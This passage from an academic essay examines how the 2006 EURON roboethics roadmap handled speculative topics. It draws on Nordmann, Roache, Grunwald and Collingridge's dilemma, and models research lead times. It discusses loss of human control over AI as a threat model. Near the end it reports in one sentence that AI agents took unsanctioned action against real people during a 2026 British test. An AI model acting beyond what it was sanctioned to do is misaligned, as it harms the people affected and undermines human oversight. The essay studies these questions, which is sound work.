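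Nordmann criticized arguments that start with a possible technology and end with a duty to act now. For example, some enthusiasts accuse anyone who doubts research into conquering ageing of letting people die. If people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder, but these enthusiasts argue as if they already could. Nordmann also gives an example from robot ethics, the argument that if machines gain ever more agency, we need to change our criminal codes to hold them responsible.

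One of his three objections to such arguments was that the evidence is poor. People often confuse what the laws of nature allow with what engineers can build. The neuroscientists who agreed in 2001 that a computer could "in principle" be conscious meant that the laws of nature allow it, which gave EURON's contributors no reason to expect such a computer within ten years.

Nordmann also objected that some futurists shifted the burden of proof. Nick Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone picturing 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption, so it was important to consider that intelligent machines might exist within 50 years. Nordmann thought this treated uncertainty as a reason to take the possibility seriously. He contrasted it with global warming, where people made sure the trend was real before looking for ways to slow it. Bostrom's argument now looks like a poor example for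 Nordmann to have chosen. Bostrom had asked only that people consider the possibility, and twenty years later governments and laboratories are treating loss of control as a practical problem.

The second objection is that ethical concern is a "scarce resource". While ethicists discussed machines that might read thoughts, they neglected deep-brain stimulation, in which implants already altered patients' movements and moods. EURON's contributors could likewise argue that discussing speculative problems would take attention away from military robots, which armies were already using.

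Nordmann's third objection is that we can't intelligibly imagine ourselves as something other than we are, so we have no standpoint from which to judge an enhanced humanity. The objection applies less to robots, because we can ask whether a machine can suffer without imagining a better version of ourselves.

Ethical debate can also make a technology look more certain than it is. In a later commentary, *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) observed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical discussion of it, because the discussion lent credibility to their promises. A debate about robot rights could lend similar credibility to a company that wants its robots to seem more capable than they are.

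The EURON roadmap used the distant future to explain why its field mattered, but limited the field's scope to the near future. In the introduction, Veruggio forecast that humanity would live this century alongside "the first alien intelligence we have ever come into contact with". Two pages later, the roadmap called it premature to ask whether a robot might be conscious.

Nordmann welcomed thought experiments about the future as long as nobody mistook them for forecasts. He also accepted reasonable extrapolations. One sign of a reasonable extrapolation was that funded research was already based on the scenario. By that test, machine consciousness belonged on the agenda in 2006, because a British research council had been funding Owen Holland's robot since 2004. Long-run risk is less clear, because most of those with funding to study superhuman machines wanted to make them safe and were not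 building them.

The test is seriously flawed as a way to set an agenda. A subject that funders ignore will fail it, and that failure then becomes a reason to keep ignoring the subject, which perpetuates undone science.

### Roache, Grunwald and the replies

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. On this view, ethicists should work on whatever would do the most good, which matters more than whether a problem is current or likely. A sufficiently terrible outcome can therefore deserve preparation even if it is improbable.

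Nordmann and Rip conceded that speculation is part of how ethics works, but they thought its defenders had overlooked that time spent on one question can't be spent on another. They wanted "reality checks" on predictions and a way to hold people accountable for their promises.

This answer does not refute Roache, who also wanted to weigh benefits against drawbacks. The two sides disagree about how likely the distant problem is, how bad it would be, and how much useful work the speculation displaces. In robot ethics, it probably displaced little. A philosopher who spent 2006 thinking about machine consciousness might otherwise have worked on animal minds rather than on who should pay when a hospital robot injures a patient. The argument from scarce attention is stronger for a workshop with five days or a funder with a fixed budget.

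In *From Nano to Quantum*, Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025) look back on nanotechnology and largely side with Nordmann. They write that people overstress what is new about a technology in its early years, which can lead to speculation and misdirected effort. They also warn against dismissing every development as a repeat of past concerns. Shelley-Egan had worked on DEEPEN, a European project of 2006 to 2009 that urged ethicists to move away from speculative debate, so the article is a participant's reflection and not an independent test.

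Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, took a position between the two. He thought speculation has a place in reflection on future technology, as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. He called the result explorative philosophy, which includes the study of human nature and of knowledge, rather than applied ethics.

The EURON roadmap left out robot consciousness as a problem for later. A better defence was available. Because the roadmap was about applied ethics, it could have said that robot consciousness belonged to a different kind of inquiry. That would have implied that philosophers could start on the problem immediately, as some already had.

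De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, makes a similar division by stage of development. When a technology is immature, ethicists can study people's hopes, fears and assumptions about it, and who has the power to shape its future. As it matures, they can say more about its consequences. In 2006 it was too early to write rules for the treatment of conscious robots, but ethicists could already ask who expected such robots and why. Veruggio did this a few years later, when he criticised the "Pinocchio principle".

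Others have defended speculation. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, a reply that draws mainly on computing, argues that it lets people raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. De Pagter (2021), in *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing*, thinks that debating whether robots could have moral or legal status helps governments work out what they may need to regulate. Researchers can gather some of the evidence before anyone has built an autonomous robot, by imitating its autonomy in "Wizard of Oz" studies and watching how people respond. These studies reveal a good deal about people, but they can't show whether the robot feels anything.

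### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for better evidence has a drawback, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it but don't know what harmful effects it will have. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains this with Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered its design, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today the harm is obvious, but the car is hard to change because so many other technologies depend on it. Early ignorance can be even greater during basic research, when, as Philip Brey (2012) points out, people may not yet know what devices will come out of it.

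Collingridge thought that attempts to predict better would fail, and recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much of it to buy without some ability to predict. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring car exhaust. Croy's alternative is to pursue several different approaches while knowledge is scarce, make sure some are easy to correct, and narrow the choice as predictions improve.

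Croy's objection is much weaker against a research agenda than against a car, because a committee can reopen a question by holding a meeting, while changing a car can require a new factory. His alternative also suggests that EURON's contributors could have taken a middle course by recommending a small amount of work on the subjects they postponed.

Even a regular review may not be enough. De Jong gives the example of large quantum computers, which could break the encryption that protects today's communications. Designers can't fully remove that risk by keeping the machines adaptable, because it comes from what the machines are for. Loss of control over AI is a more severe case of the same difficulty. A review can't help once people can no longer correct the system, so the work has to be finished before then.

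### A problem that arrives in year 18

Suppose a committee writes an agenda in year 0, and a problem will arrive in year 18. Researchers will need 15 years to prepare for it, so they should start in year 3. The table compares what happens if they wait until the problem falls within the agenda's window.

| Window | Research starts | Research ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years, renewed every year | Year 8 | Year 23, five years late |
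| Ten years, renewed every five years | Year 10 | Year 25, seven years late |
| Ten years, never renewed | Never | Never |
| Twenty years | Year 0 | Year 15, three years early |

If a problem will arrive in year 18 and needs 15 years of research, a ten-year roadmap renewed every year will first include it in year 8, and the research will finish five years late. The delay is the research time minus the number of years the roadmap covers. It would be the same if the problem arrived in year 40, because research would start in year 30. A committee that postpones a problem therefore has to estimate how long preparation will take as well as how far off the problem is. EURON's contributors gave only a time range for developments in robotics. EURON's general roadmap covered 20 years, so it would have included the year 18 problem from the start.

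The opposing cost is that the problem may never arrive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it will, and that everyone will know by year 8 whether it is coming. If researchers start in year 3 and it is not coming, they have wasted five years of work. If it is coming, they have saved the world five years of facing it unprepared. Starting early pays on average when

0.1 × 5 years of harm > 0.9 × 5 years of research costs,

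which means that a year unprepared must cost more than nine times as much as a year of research. If the chance is only 1%, it must cost more than 99 times as much.

That threshold is easy to meet when the work costs only a few philosophers' salaries and the possible harm is large, which is Roache's point expressed in numbers. But nobody in 2006 could have supported the 10% figure, and the same calculation would also justify work on many other unlikely disasters. Demanding evidence, as Nordmann does, is a way to choose among them.

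A problem can also arise in a form that makes earlier work on it less useful. Writers in 2006 compared robots with slaves and human workers, but the question of machine consciousness came back with language models, which have no bodies. Some early safety researchers studied programs that would prove things about their own successors, whereas the systems that worry people in 2026 learn from data. Some of the early work still applies, because the problem of telling whether a machine has experiences is much the same for a robot and a chatbot. Early research is more likely to remain useful after the technology changes if it is general, and detailed rules for humanoids would not have been worth the effort.

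### The 2006 window in 2016 and in 2026

The roadmap's ten-year window closed in 2016.

| Subject | How the exclusion looked in 2016 | How it looked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot consciousness and rights | The forecast had held, but a review was due | "Not yet" was no longer a good reason to postpone research |
| Robots' own moral decisions | Wrong as "not yet", defensible as "not our task" | Researchers had made the subject part of ordinary AI development |
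| Loss of control over very capable AI | Still distant, but researchers had experiments to run | A current problem |

The contributors made a good forecast about consciousness. There was no serious case that any robot in 2016 had feelings. Scientists still disagree in 2026 about whether any AI system could have them, so the problem may never arise. But people now have to decide how to treat systems whose status is uncertain, and some companies have already taken precautions.

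A ten-year window, even one renewed every year, was probably too short to prepare for the question of AI consciousness. The most influential indicators of consciousness in AI appeared 17 years after the roadmap, and researchers still dispute them. Few people worked on the question for most of that time, so a larger effort might have been quicker, but it still seems unlikely that ten years would have been enough.

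Putting off the study of robots' moral decisions was a mistake that the contributors could have avoided, given the works in their own reference list. The damage was limited because machine ethics researchers kept studying the subject without them.

Long-run risk is harder to judge because the contributors gave no reason for omitting it. The omission fits badly with their advice elsewhere in the roadmap that professionals follow the precautionary principle. The version they quoted calls for precautions against threats to human health or the environment even before scientists have fully established cause and effect. That covers a machine that might escape human control, but not one that might suffer. The contributors also agreed that precaution should not paralyse science, but a paragraph on long-run risk was unlikely to do so.

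If loss of control became a current problem around 2026, a roadmap with a ten-year window, renewed yearly, would have first included it in about 2016, roughly when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the American federal research plan came out. AI researchers as a whole therefore behaved much as if they had such a window, though nobody planned it. Ten years does not seem to have been enough, because in 2026 AI agents were still taking unsanctioned action against real people during a routine British test.

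The roadmap had no comparable means of catching up. Veruggio called it an "Open Work" that future events would help to define, and he invited others to contribute. In the final recommendations, the contributors proposed four steps:

- taking roboethics to the European Group on Ethics
- building a community along the lines of bioethics committees
- starting a special interest group within EURON
- promoting public discussion

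Neither the invitation nor the recommendations set a date or named an event for reconsidering the exclusions, and nobody was responsible for noticing when the ten years ended. The European Group considered the moral standing of machines in 2018, two years after that period ended, but its argument did not depend on the roadmap or its timetable.

Later committees did a little better. The White House report of 2016 included milestones, and the European guidelines of 2019 included regular reassessment. But a milestone helps only if it comes early enough for researchers to prepare. If they need 15 years and the milestone appears five years before the problem, they will finish ten years late.
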